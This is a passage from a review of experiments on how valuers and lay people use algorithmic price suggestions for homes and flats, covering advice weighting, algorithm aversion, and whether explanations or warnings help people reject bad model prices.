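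The two experts who succeeded on C5 may have done so for different reasons. Expert 5 rated the suggestion as not helpful at all and departed far from it on three of the five flats. Someone who does that will occasionally be right by chance, so luck is a more likely explanation for Expert 5 than for Expert 4, who departed far from the suggestion only once. Either expert could have already known the flat, although the company's records showed that no participant had valued or listed it before.

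The explanations for the largest individual errors are mostly guesses. Kmen and colleagues attribute Expert 5's 72% overestimate to relying too much on internal tools, Expert 3's errors to stress, and Expert 13's to rushing the later part of the session. The stress explanation has some support, because Expert 3 reported high mental demand in the workload questionnaire. Rushing fits less well, because one of Expert 13's two large errors was on C2, the second flat of the set. The researchers did not collect the experts' accounts of their reasoning, and a typing error would explain Expert 5's overestimate as well as a misjudgement would.

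### Calling a flat unusual after the sale

Kmen and colleagues call C1 and C5 outliers because the model priced them poorly. Defining outliers this way makes it almost inevitable that the suggestion looks harmful on them. Suppose a set of flats were identical, the model's errors on them were pure chance, and experts always moved 70% of the way towards its price. A 5% model error would then contribute 3.5 percentage points of error to the final estimate, and a 30% error would contribute 21. Anyone who sorted these flats by the model's error would find that suggestions helped on "ordinary" flats and did harm on "unusual" ones, even though the flats were identical.

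Valuers don't yet know the sale price, so they cannot use it to sort ordinary homes from unusual ones. The advice to trust the model on ordinary homes and ignore it on unusual ones is useful only if valuers can tell them apart by something they can observe before the sale.

In the team's earlier article on the model, published in 2024, Kmen and colleagues describe a building where 26 flats had sold. The model's average error there was 1%, but its errors on individual flats ranged from 25% too low to 26% too high, even though the flats were nearly identical on paper. If flats are classed as ordinary or unusual by the size of the model's error, this building contained both kinds, and the data gave no way to tell them apart.

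Errors as large as those on C1 and C5 were also not rare for this model. If its errors follow a bell curve and average 14% in size, as they did on the 2022 sales, it will be off by more than 21% on over one flat in five, and by more than 31.5% on about one in 14. A set of five flats would then include two errors of at least 21% about three times in ten. Removing such flats as outliers makes the model look more reliable than a valuer using it every day would find it.

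An agent can sometimes tell that a suggested price is wrong. When Kmen and colleagues examined the most extreme errors of an earlier version of the model, they often found luxury homes, which are rare and scattered across the city, so the model had few similar sales to learn from. In a new building in Vienna's 9th district, four small flats sold in September 2014 for about €6,000 per square metre, but the model had priced them at about €2,750. In another new building in the same district, sold a month later, its errors ranged from 37% too low to 1% too high. The researchers suspected that cheaper sales near the first building had lowered the model's estimates there, or that a relevant feature was missing. An agent who knew the street could well have noticed that the model's price was less than half the going rate.

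Other errors come without warning. In the same investigation, some flats had sold for far less than their location and appearance suggested, and details of the buyer and seller did not explain why. Kmen and colleagues list financial distress among sellers and agreements with existing tenants as possible reasons, and note that both are hard to detect from public information. C5 looks like such a flat. It was a first sale by a developer, so an existing tenant is unlikely to explain the price, but developers may also have reasons to sell cheaply.

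This changes how the experts' performance on C5 should be judged. Suppose the flat sold for €300,000 but would have fetched €380,000 in a normal sale. The model's price would be about €395,000. An appraiser who settled on €380,000 would be almost 27% out when compared with the sale price, as in the experiment, but exactly right about market value. Experts 4 and 5, who came within 5% of the sale price, would have undervalued the flat by at least 17%. The experiment's only two successful rejections of a bad price may therefore have been valuation errors that happened to match an unusual sale. They would still have been useful to an agent trying to predict the actual sale price.

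Some methods can identify doubtful prices before a sale. Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction*, used 26,362 flat sales in Oslo to calculate a range around each model price. The basic method sets aside some past sales that the model has not learned from and measures how far the model's prices were from the actual ones. For example, if 90% of those errors were below 20%, a new price gets a margin of 20% on either side. About 90% of future sale prices should then fall within the range, provided the sales resemble the past ones.

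A single margin for the whole city is too wide in some districts and too narrow in others. Hjort and colleagues therefore gave more weight to errors on nearby sales, which made the ranges more consistently reliable across Oslo. Using such ranges, researchers could define hard flats as those with wide ranges and choose equal numbers of hard and easy flats for each condition without looking at the model's errors on those flats.

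This would not have caught everything. Hjort and colleagues point out that valuation models usually lack information about the floor plan, interior quality and exterior design. They add that the weather on the day of the viewing or the course of the bidding may also affect the price. A wide range can indicate that the model often goes wrong in an area, but it can't identify a single flat whose owner needs to sell quickly in a building where the model is usually accurate.

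An experimenter can also decide in advance which suggestions will be wrong by raising or lowering the model's price on randomly chosen flats, much as Northcraft and Neale altered the list prices in Tucson. This would separate the effect of a bad suggestion from the effect of an unusual flat or sale. Some participants would need to see each flat with a good price and others with a bad one, which would take far more people than the 13 experts in Vienna.

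## Experiments in which lay people price homes with algorithmic advice

Lay people are much easier to recruit than valuers, so the largest pricing experiments use them. In *(De)Noise* (2024), Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues calculated that they needed 110 people in each of five groups for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation). They added 20% to allow for dropouts and recruited 660 people online at £3.10 each, about £2,000 in total.

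With hundreds of lay participants, researchers can randomise who sees the model's price and have everyone value the same flats. A difference between the groups then can't arise because one group's flats were harder to value, as it could in Vienna. But lay people usually lack a valuer's local knowledge and sales databases, and no client or court holds them responsible for mistakes. Their own estimates are probably worse than a professional's, so they have more to gain from a good model.

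### Airbnb prices in Vienna

*Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 1,489 people estimated the nightly price of ten Airbnb flats in Vienna. The participants were about 25 on average, and roughly half were Austrian. They saw each flat's photo, description, review scores and location on a map. The correct answer was the listed price, so the experiment tested knowledge of short-term rents rather than sale prices.

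In the experiment, 500 people were randomly assigned to a comparison group that received no advice. The other 989 gave a first estimate, saw an algorithm's price and then gave a final estimate, so the experiment also recorded how much each of them changed their estimate.

The algorithm was a random forest, which averages the estimates of many decision trees. The researchers built it from 5,426 listings priced between $30 and $300 a night. It used eight features, including the district, the number of beds and the average review score. It did not use the photo, the description or the exact location, which the participants could see.

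Greiner and colleagues also varied the pay and the description of the advice. Some participants received a fixed payment, some earned more for accurate estimates, and others competed in a tournament. About half of those who received advice read that it came from an AI algorithm. The rest read that it came from a "human-centered AI" that also drew on five people who had experience pricing Airbnb flats and knew Vienna's housing sector.

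### How much weight the advice deserved

Weight of advice shows how far people moved, but not how far they should have moved. To find out what each source was worth, the researchers ran a regression that predicted the true price from a person's first estimate and the algorithm's advice. For people who saw the plain AI label, the best prediction was

price = 0.053 × first estimate + 0.849 × advice

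Suppose someone first guesses $100 and the algorithm's price is $80. The formula gives a prediction of about $73. Raising the first guess by $10 would increase the prediction by only 53 cents, compared with about $8.50 for the same increase in the algorithm's price.

The two numbers add up to about 0.9, so the formula also lowers prices by about a tenth overall. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the advice a weight of 0.94. The weight is also 0.94 for people who saw the human-centered label, and it is 0.97 for those who received no advice. On these flats, participants would have lost very little by copying the algorithm's price. The photo and the map gave them information the algorithm lacked, but most of them evidently could not use it to set a better price.

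Participants gave the advice much less weight than that. In the regressions' baseline case, one particular flat priced by people with fixed pay and the plain AI label, the weight was between 0.30 and 0.42. Participants in the same group later rated their use of the algorithm at about 47, compared with about 82 for their use of the other information about the flats.

The weight of 0.94 applies to these participants and these flats. First estimates might have been more useful if the set had included more unusual flats, and a professional's first estimate might deserve a weight far above 0.053 on any set of flats.

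### The effects of pay and labels

The table shows how much each change added to the weight of advice. The first two rows are for people who saw the plain AI label, and the last row is for people with fixed pay.

| Change | First flat | Flats 2–5 | Flats 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for accuracy instead of fixed pay | +0.14 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Tournament instead of fixed pay | +0.05 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
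| Human-centered label instead of plain AI | +0.09 | +0.04 | +0.05 |

The tournament's effect on the first flat and the label's effect on flats 2–5 could easily be due to chance. The label made almost no difference to people who earned more for accuracy, perhaps because they already had a reason to take the advice seriously.

In a follow-up survey of 1,516 people, the researchers tested six descriptions of how the experts had worked with the algorithm. In one, the experts adjusted the algorithm's price, and in another the algorithm adjusted theirs. The average credibility rating was about 6 out of 10 for every description.

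In the Airbnb experiment, people who earned more for accuracy spent longer on the task and relied more on the advice. This was surprising because experiments from 1986 and 1990 had found the opposite, according to *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, an earlier abstract by the same team. In those experiments, money seemed to encourage people to work harder on their own answers instead of relying on the algorithm.

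Seeing the advice reduced the average error by about $18 on the first flat and $24 on the last five, whichever label the advice had. Paying participants for accuracy did not clearly reduce errors further, partly because it made them rely on the advice only slightly more. Among people who saw advice, those who fully adopted it were on average about $3.30 more accurate than those who ignored it. At that rate, the 0.09 increase in the weight they gave the advice would improve accuracy by only about 30 cents, which is too little to detect among people whose errors vary so much.

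The $3.30 probably understates the value of following the advice, because people whose first estimates were good had less reason to change them. Greiner and colleagues also simulated everyone in a group giving the advice that group's average weight. In this simulation, paying for accuracy reduced the error by about $1.50.

On flats 2–5, the tournament reduced errors by about $10 among people without advice but made little or no difference to those with it. These results give only limited support to the claim in the earlier abstract that incentives improved performance both with and without advice.

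People who knew that advice was coming also spent about six seconds less on their first estimates. In tests where people price a home before and after seeing a suggestion, their first price may therefore be less careful than if they expected no advice.

### Thirty flats in New York

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues used flats on Manhattan's Upper West Side that owners had listed for sale between 2013 and 2015. Participants practised on ten flats and saw each one's listing price. They then priced 30 more and reviewed their estimates in one of five randomly assigned ways. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check, which left 643 participants.

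One group reviewed the flats one at a time, and a second did the same with a model's price beside each flat. A third group compared random pairs of flats. The fourth group compared pairs that software chose because the participant had probably ranked the two flats differently from most people. For example, the participant might have priced one flat below another that most people would think was cheaper. The fifth group saw pairs chosen in the same way, with a message about which flat most people would consider more expensive.

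The table shows the results. Disagreement is the average gap between a person's estimate and the average estimate of all participants for the same flat.

| Type of review | Estimates changed | Fall in average error | Fall in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, no help | 29% | $7,600 | $2,300 |
| One at a time, with the model's price | 67% | $104,900 | $122,200 |
| Random pairs | 29% | $400 | −$7,800 |
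| Chosen pairs | 39% | $33,100 | $26,500 |
| Chosen pairs with a message | 43% | $28,100 | $26,300 |

Pricing the homes a second time without advice did not significantly improve accuracy, so nearly all of the second group's improvement must have come from the model's price. Experiments in which everyone receives advice in the second round lack this comparison.

The model was a linear regression with an average error of $143,200 on flats it had not been trained on. The researchers rounded its prices to the nearest $100,000 before showing them. Participants moved 65% of their estimates towards the model's price, left 33% unchanged and moved 2% away. They copied the model's price exactly in about 31% of all estimates, nearly half of those they moved towards it.

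These conditions favoured the model. Participants saw only eight numbers for each flat, such as its floor area, monthly maintenance fee and distance from the subway, and the model used the same eight, so participants had no private information. They also tended to price the flats too low at first, and the model's prices helped correct this. A local agent would be less likely to misjudge the general price level and so would probably gain less from the advice. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also note that professionals may have fewer opportunities to benefit.

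Reviewing chosen pairs helped people put the flats in the right order as much as seeing the model's price did. The share of pairs in the wrong order fell by about five percentage points in all three groups. But if both estimates in a pair are $200,000 too low, people can't tell by comparing the two flats, which may be why the model's price reduced the average error so much more.

### Why less disagreement is not less error

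In New York, people became more accurate and agreed more with each other, but these are separate effects. For any one flat, the average squared error of a group is

(average estimate − true price)² + (standard deviation of the estimates)²

The first part of the error is the mistake the group shares, and the second is the disagreement among its members. Suppose a flat costs $1 million and people's estimates average $800,000, with a standard deviation of $300,000. Their typical error is about $361,000. If everyone moves halfway towards a model's price of $1.05 million, both parts shrink and the typical error falls to about $168,000. If the model's price were bad enough, moving halfway towards it would still halve the disagreement but would make the shared mistake larger, as with the converted chapel.

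The software that chose the pairs learned only from people's opinions about which of two flats was more expensive, not from actual prices. It predicted the majority's opinion correctly for 98.4% of pairs, and its predictions matched the true price order for 88.5%. Moving people towards the majority improved accuracy because the majority was usually right. If most people misjudged a certain kind of flat, the software would spread their mistake.

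Bad advice can also increase disagreement. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues ran a pilot study on predicting criminal risk, with advice that was right only 58% of the time. The advice made people agree more on some cases and less on others. Agreement typically fell where people had been right at first and the advice led some of them to change their answers.

The same could happen with prices. If ten valuers all correctly price a flat at €400,000 and five then adopt a model's price of €300,000, the two groups end up €100,000 apart. A firm that monitors only how much its valuers agree could not tell whether a change in agreement was good or bad.

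### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Many researchers expect people to distrust a price suggested by an algorithm, a reluctance called algorithm aversion. Much of the evidence for it comes from a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people became less willing to choose an algorithm's forecast after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was more accurate than a person's.

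*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) tested whether people rely more on the same advice when it is labelled as coming from an algorithm or from other people. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photo, saw the figure 163 pounds, and could then revise their guess. Those who thought the figure came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way toward it on average, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people. People also relied more on advice about song rankings and romantic attraction when it was labelled as algorithmic. The paper calls this preference algorithm appreciation. When 119 academics predicted the result for romantic attraction, they expected on average that people would rely more on advice from other people.

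People can prefer an algorithm's advice to another person's and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that it came from an algorithm using 314 people's estimates. They set the ideal weight at 0.5 for the single person's advice and 1 for the algorithm's, because an average of 314 estimates should be much more accurate than one person's guess. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they fell further short of the ideal with the algorithm.

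People also tend to favour their own judgement. When choosing whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88% of participants chose an algorithm's over another participant's, but only 66% chose the algorithm's over their own.

Later research broadly supports the finding for people in general. *Algorithmic versus Human Advice* (You, Yang and Li, 2022) reports five experiments in which people generally followed an algorithm's advice more than identical human advice, although the effect depended on whether and how they saw the adviser's past performance. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of experiments from 2020 to 2026, concludes that the evidence challenges simple accounts of algorithm aversion.

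Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, whereas a working valuer may see a model misprice homes every month. The 2015 study suggests that this experience could make valuers trust the model less. Most of these experiments also gave participants good advice. Daschner and Obermaier, in *Do We Use Relatively Bad (Algorithmic) Advice?*, point out that research on getting people to use algorithms more has largely ignored the risk of bad advice.

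### Seventy national security professionals

Logg and colleagues also tested whether experts behave differently by comparing 301 lay people with 70 professionals in American national security, mostly government employees or contractors. Everyone guessed the weight of the man in the photo and made three forecasts. They then received advice labelled as coming from either an algorithm or people, and could change their answers.

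The table gives the advice for each forecast and its Brier score, which measures the error of a probability forecast from 0 (perfect) to 2 (the worst possible). Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

| Forecast | Advice | Outcome | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 | 20% | No | 0.08 |
| A North American country, the EU or an EU member imposes sanctions over a cyberattack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes | 1.55 |
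| Britain formally starts the process of leaving the EU before July 2017 | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |

As in the earlier experiments, the lay people gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than from people. The professionals gave little weight to either. Their forecasts were less accurate than the lay people's when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, and about equally accurate when it was labeled as coming from people. Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals lost accuracy by ignoring good advice.

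There is fairly strong evidence that the professionals relied less on advice, but much weaker evidence that this made them less accurate, because it comes from only three events. Someone who copied the advice on all three would have had an average Brier score of 0.68, worse than always saying 50%. Most of that error came from the sanctions, which were announced on 29 December 2016. If they had been announced a few days later, the average would have been 0.18, and ignoring the advice would probably have appeared to reduce accuracy more.

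The advice could still have helped overall, since combining two forecasts can produce one more accurate than either. But three outcomes are too few to show how much weight participants should have given it. The two groups also differed in ways other than expertise, since the professionals were older on average and 67 of the 70 were men.

### When experts should give advice less weight

An expert may be right to rely on a model less than a lay person does. In the earlier example of a model with a 9% error, the averaging formula gave the model a weight of 0.70 for an expert with a 12% error, but only 0.23 for one with a 6% error. With the same correlation of 0.3, a lay person with a 30% error should copy the model. If all three gave the model a weight of 0.4, the more accurate expert would rely on it too much and the other two too little.

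Experts are also right to rely less on the advice when they know something important about the home that the model doesn't include. Neither reason justifies ignoring good advice on an unfamiliar subject. For example, the national security professionals had no obvious advantage in guessing a stranger's weight, and the advice was off by only one pound.

Property professionals have not shown the same general resistance to advice. In Tucson, the list price influenced the agents almost as much as it influenced the students. In Vienna, most experts stayed close to the suggested prices, even the two prices that were badly wrong. However, they believed that the suggestions came from a colleague.

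Researchers could repeat the Airbnb regression with professionals' unaided estimates and sale prices to find out how much weight valuers should give a model. The Vienna experiment had too few flats for this. A useful test would need many more, including enough unusual ones to show whether the right weight differs for them.

Even then, valuers might follow a model for reasons other than accuracy. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch studied why managers use human and algorithmic advice, and concluded that sharing responsibility mattered more than making accurate decisions. A valuer who could be sued over a bad valuation might therefore stay close to the model's price to share the blame, a reason that lay people in an online experiment don't have.

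## Whether explanations and error ranges help people catch a bad estimate

To do better than giving every suggested price the same weight, a valuer needs some sign of which ones are bad. Software can display an explanation, such as the amount the model assigns to each feature, or a range within which the sale price will probably fall. Researchers have tested such displays mostly on lay people pricing homes online.

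An explanation or error range can make people trust the model more, make their estimates more accurate on average, or help them reject a price that is badly wrong. It can have one of these effects without the others. If a model is usually right, a display that persuades people to copy every price will increase trust and improve average accuracy, but people will also copy the model's worst mistakes.

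### A one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms

This line of work goes back to *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). The researchers ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 lay people in the United States and published their hypotheses before each experiment.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people were randomly assigned to five groups and priced flats on Manhattan's Upper West Side. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat. Four groups also saw a price from a linear regression, and the fifth had no model. Only the presentation of the model differed between the four groups. Two had a model that used just the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other two had one that used all eight facts. Within each pair, one group saw the model's workings, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square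 foot, while the other saw only the price.

The two models were about equally accurate, and they gave the same rounded price for all but one flat. Participants practised on ten flats and learned what each had sold for. Then, for each of 12 new flats, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

The first ten of these flats were ordinary. The 11th was a real one-bedroom flat with two bathrooms, and the 12th was an invented one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. Extra bathrooms usually come with extra bedrooms, but neither model accounted for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. The two additional bathrooms in the 12th flat added $700,000 to its predicted price, which few buyers would pay for extra bathrooms in a one-bedroom home.

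On the ordinary flats, people with a model were more accurate than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying the model's prices. Showing them how the model worked did not make them follow it more closely. People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its prices, yet their own estimates were as far from the model's as those of people who saw only the eight-feature model's prices. They were also more confident in their model by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, a difference that did not clearly reappear in the second experiment.

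On the 11th flat, people who had a model's help estimated the price less accurately than people who didn't, and those who could see how the model calculated its price made the largest errors. On the 12th, people who could see the calculation stayed closer to the model's price. That flat had no sale price to compare with their estimates, so staying close can be judged a mistake only because the model's price was plainly too high.

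The result for the 12th flat is more convincing than the one for the 11th. On the 11th, seeing the model's workings made no clear difference to how far people moved from its price, which fits poorly with the larger errors. The effect on the 12th flat appeared again in the second experiment, where 750 new participants saw the same flats with prices divided by ten to match typical American homes, so unfamiliarity with New York prices doesn't explain it.

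### Why seeing the workings hid the mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two reasons. One is that a screen full of numbers distracts people, making them less likely to notice a flat's odd layout. In both experiments, people who saw all eight amounts also had the largest average errors on ordinary flats. The researchers noticed this pattern only after collecting the data, so it is weaker evidence than the results of the tests they had planned.

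The other reason is anchoring. People could see their guess of the model's price while they gave their own estimate. Those who saw how the two-feature model worked guessed its price fairly accurately, so the number in front of them was high. Those who didn't see how it worked guessed too low, and seem to have wrongly assumed that the model would lower its price for the flat's layout. Their low guesses may have pulled their own estimates towards a more sensible price.

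In the third experiment, the 1,000 participants instead priced all 12 flats before they knew there was a model, then saw its prices and revised their estimates. This time, seeing the model's workings did no detectable harm. Both explanations fit this result, because people had already looked at each flat without distraction, and the number in front of them was now their own first estimate.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, separated the two explanations. The researchers no longer asked participants to guess the model's price, which removed the anchor. Two invented flats each had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Above these flats, half the participants saw a red warning that the combination was unusual and that they should take it into account.

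Without the warning, people again stayed closer to the model's inflated prices if they saw its workings, even though they had made no guess that could anchor them. When people were warned, they moved further from those prices, and seeing the workings no longer made a clear difference.

This supports the distraction explanation but does not prove it. Some people may also have accepted the $350,000 listed for each bathroom as a reason for the high price. The warning would have made that less likely too, by suggesting that the usual amount did not apply.

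The warning was the only display in the four experiments that clearly helped people reject a bad price. However, the researchers had designed the flats, so they knew which prices were too high and attached the warning only to those. Real software would have to find the unusual homes, and some of these would have good prices. A warning could then lead valuers to reject prices they should have kept, a mistake that several of the experts in Vienna made even without a warning. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases, but they did not test one.

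Software that can detect a doubtful case could also withhold its price estimate. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* cites work by Bondi and colleagues (2022) showing that people can perform better when they learn that an AI system has passed a case to them but do not see its prediction. For a home with an odd layout, the valuer would know to look closely but would have no number to anchor on.

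### First estimates that are no longer independent

In the third experiment, people who were told that the same prices came from a human expert gave them about as much weight as people who believed they came from a model. In the experiments on algorithm appreciation, by contrast, people relied more on advice labelled as algorithmic. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the label mattered less here because participants saw the adviser's prices for a dozen flats. If professionals respond in the same way, the false label in the Vienna experiment may not have affected its results much.

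Asking people to price a home first may protect them from a bad suggestion, but a pilot for the third experiment showed a limit. Participants priced one flat, saw the model's price, revised their estimate and moved on to the next flat. Those who could see how the two-feature model worked soon gave first estimates closer to the model's prices, which they had not yet seen. The researchers suspect that these participants had learned the amounts the model assigned to bathrooms and floor area and were applying them.

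A valuer who uses a simple model every day could learn its rules in the same way. Their estimate might then not be independent of the model, even if they wrote it down before opening the software.

### Models with information that people lack

The people who used the two-feature model had six more facts about each flat than the model. These facts added very little useful information, since a model that included them was no more accurate. By contrast, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* describes an experiment that deliberately gave the model useful information that people lacked.

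The researchers showed each of 421 participants 12 houses in Ames, Iowa. Participants saw six features of each house, but the researchers disguised two of them, the year of remodelling and the rating of materials and finish, by labelling them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaling their values so that they meant nothing to a reader. One pricing model used all six features and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first model's data to make the two about equally accurate, with mean absolute percentage errors of 14.3% and 14.5%.

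They also calculated how much each model could add to what people already knew. They used a program to predict sale prices, first from people's unaided estimates alone and then from those estimates combined with the model's prices. The difference in error is the most that an ideal user could gain from the model. It was 4.6 percentage points for the six-feature model and 2.0 points for the four-feature model, even though the two models were similarly accurate.

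Participants priced all 12 houses unaided, then revised their estimates with one of three displays. Some saw only the model's price. Others also saw SHAP values, which divide the gap between a typical price and the model's price for a house among that house's features. For one house built in 1900, the display subtracted $7,500 for its age and $13,300 for having no fireplace. A third group saw the same values, with highlighting on the features through which the model's price added the most information beyond people's own estimates, based on an earlier sample of participants.

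The table shows how far the average error fell between the first and second estimates, in percentage points.

| Display | Six-feature model | Four-feature model |
|---|---|---|
| Price only, or price with SHAP values | 5.9 | About 6.3 |
| Price with SHAP values and highlights | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| Average of all displays | 6.2 | 6.0 |

The figure of 6.3 is worked out from the other results and assumes that the groups were about the same size.

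Most of the improvement came from seeing the price itself. With the six-feature model, adding SHAP values led to no measurable further improvement, and adding highlights led to about one point more. With the four-feature model, people who saw the highlights improved about one point less than the others. The highlights may have made that model's price look less useful than it was, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

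The researchers conclude that a model with more complementary information leads to better joint decisions. The averages in the last row support this only narrowly, and the whole advantage came from people who saw the highlights. Among people who didn't see them, the model with less complementary information did at least as well. A model's useful information evidently isn't enough if people cannot tell when the price reflects it.

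None of these figures measures whether people became better at rejecting a bad price. People can reduce their average error just by moving closer to a model that is usually more accurate than they are. To test this, researchers would need to report results separately for houses the model priced badly.

The Ames experiment also reverses the usual position of a valuer, who has often seen something missing from the model's data. An earlier house-price experiment came closer to the usual position by withholding from the model the features that best predicted price. The Ames experiment is more relevant to a valuer whose software uses, say, a neighbourhood index whose effect on price they cannot estimate.

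### Software that decides when to ask for a revision

*OmniMechanism Design* uses the Ames data to train a program that decides what to do with each person's first estimate. The program can keep the person's price, use one of the two models' prices, or show the person one of the models with one of the three displays and then ask for a revision. Its inputs are the features of the house, the person's first estimate and both models' prices. The program also receives a fixed penalty for each revision it requests, because revising takes the person's time.

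They trained it on some participants and tested it on 1,044 estimates from 87 others. When revisions cost nothing, it made the following choices.

| Final price | Cases |
|---|---|
| The person's first estimate | 67 |
| The six-feature model's price | 473 |
| The four-feature model's price | 475 |
| A revised estimate from the person | 29 |

The program's average error was 10.5%, compared with 13.4% for always using the four-feature model, the best single policy in training. The program rarely asked for a revision, and the revisions in this calculation came from a simulation of how people respond to advice. With real recorded answers, the error was 10.6% whether or not the program could ask for revisions, so its gain came from choosing among prices that were already available.

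A program that chose well among the person's estimate and the two models' prices would be valuable, because when it keeps the person's estimate, it in effect rejects both models' prices. But the result varied when the researchers repeated the procedure twice with the participants divided differently. In one repeat, the program's error was 10.3%, against 13.3% for the four-feature model. In the other, the program did no better than the model, with an error of 13.9% against 13.8%.

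A more basic problem is that the training and test participants, though separate, priced houses from the same set of 240. With 1,044 training cases, each house appeared about four times on average, and the program learned from its actual sale price. It could therefore have learned which model happened to be closer for a particular house and applied that when the house came up again. A lender could not get this help with a home that has yet to sell. Testing the program on new houses as well as new people would show how much of the gain remains.

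### Explanations that increase trust

An explanation can also be counterfactual, meaning that it describes what would have to change for the model to give a different price. For example, the model's price might be €50,000 lower if the living area were 95 square metres instead of 110. An interval-based version gives a range of values for the living area, such as 92 to 98 square metres. Because this range describes the feature and not the likely sale price, readers can't use it to judge how uncertain the model's price is.

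In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations on 236 people recruited online. The houses came from an artificial dataset based on the Dutch market, and a random forest with ten features estimated their prices. Participants were randomly assigned to receive no explanation, SHAP values, single-value counterfactuals or interval-based counterfactuals. Both kinds of counterfactual described changes that would lower the model's price by €50,000.

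For the first 20 houses, participants saw the model's price and their assigned explanation, gave an estimate and then learned the true price. People with interval-based explanations made smaller errors than people with no explanation. The other two explanations also seemed to help a little, but their effects could more easily be due to chance.

Röber and colleagues overstate their results when they write that these clearly show the superiority of interval-based explanations. The estimated improvement with single-value counterfactuals was about three-quarters as large as with intervals, and the differences between the three kinds of explanation were not statistically significant. Two explanations may be equally good even if one passes a significance test and the other narrowly fails it.

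For the next 20 houses, participants estimated both the true price and the model's price before seeing either. The explanations made no clear difference to either estimate. This suggests that seeing explanations in the first part had not taught people to predict the model's behaviour, a skill that might have helped them anticipate its mistakes.

For each of the last 30 houses, participants chose whether the AI's price or their own would count towards their chance of winning a gift card. People who had seen interval-based explanations chose the AI more often than those who had seen none. Participants chose before seeing the AI's price, so their choices measured general trust in the model, not whether they could notice and reject a bad price.

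On half of these houses, the researchers hid three of the ten features from participants. People in every group then chose the AI in most cases, and the explanations no longer made a clear difference. People apparently didn't need an explanation to see that relying on the AI is sensible when it has data they lack, and they did make larger errors on these houses when they relied on themselves.

It is harder to say whether the extra trust was justified. Röber and colleagues used one model of fixed accuracy, and they acknowledge that they would have needed to vary its accuracy to find out. An explanation that increased reliance on a poor model by the same amount would be harmful. The researchers also removed extreme estimates before the analysis. This is common in online studies, where some people answer carelessly, but in Vienna a single very large error was enough to reverse the result.

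### Explaining a price through comparable sales

Valuers justify their prices with comparable sales, adjusted for differences from the home being valued. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents software that explains a model's price the same way. The software selects similar homes that have sold, then changes their features one at a time until they match the home being valued, using the model to estimate the change in price at each step.

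The paper's example is a house near Seattle with 910 square feet of living space. The table shows the adjustments to the first comparable, in rounded figures.

| Step | Change | Running price |
|---|---|---|
| Sale price of the comparable | | $600,000 |
| Living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| Condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
| Distance to downtown from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

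A second comparable sold for $710,000, or $662,300 after adjustments. The software averages the two adjusted prices, giving slightly more weight to the second because it is more similar, and estimates a value of $620,200.

The model's direct price for the same house is only $504,600. The display shows that the model priced the two comparables 7.6% and 11.3% below what they sold for, which may explain the difference. The model's price may well be too low for this house too, and starting from real sale prices corrects for some of that.

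A valuer could also question the last step in the table, which adds $44,800 for being 0.05 miles (about 80 metres) closer to downtown. Few people would accept that adjustment from a colleague. A single suggested price would have hidden both warning signs.

Zhang and colleagues watched 25 students use the software while thinking aloud. One noticed that the model was too low on all the comparables and raised the estimate. Others found it hard to adjust the estimate when the model was too high on some comparables and too low on others. The students also grew less careful. One was convinced by the adjusted prices after a few practice cases and then felt too lazy to open the detailed steps. Another followed the software's figure after checking only that each adjustment went in a sensible direction, a check that the $44,800 step would pass.

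The main experiment had 330 online participants, who estimated either house prices or salaries. All of them saw comparables, in one of four versions:

- comparables alone
- comparables with a regression fitted to them
- comparables with each feature adjusted in a single step at a constant rate
- comparables with the gradual adjustments described above

People with gradual adjustments had smaller errors than people with the other versions. Errors also fell when people saw two comparables instead of one, but rose again between three and four.

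Despite these gains, participants rated all four versions about equally helpful and easy to use, so asking users which display they prefer would not have identified the most accurate one. The results cover both houses and salaries, though Zhang and colleagues found no sign that the display's effect differed between them.

Like the Ames study, this one measured average accuracy. It didn't look separately at the homes that the model had priced badly, so we can't tell from it whether participants used the warning signs to reject a price. The display would allow such a test, because it gives people real sales to check the model against.

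### What five property professionals said

Zhang and colleagues also interviewed five property professionals with three to seven years' experience. Four had experience of valuing homes, and one was a business analyst who works with valuers. The interviews recorded their opinions of the software but did not test their accuracy.

All five were willing to try an AI tool. They liked that it could examine more sales than a person can, and two said they often struggle to find enough comparables. They also wanted explanations. One, who values homes for banks, "would not trust an AI prediction without any explanations". Another thought comparables with adjustments would be the ideal explanation, because valuers could quickly check reasoning that follows their own practice.

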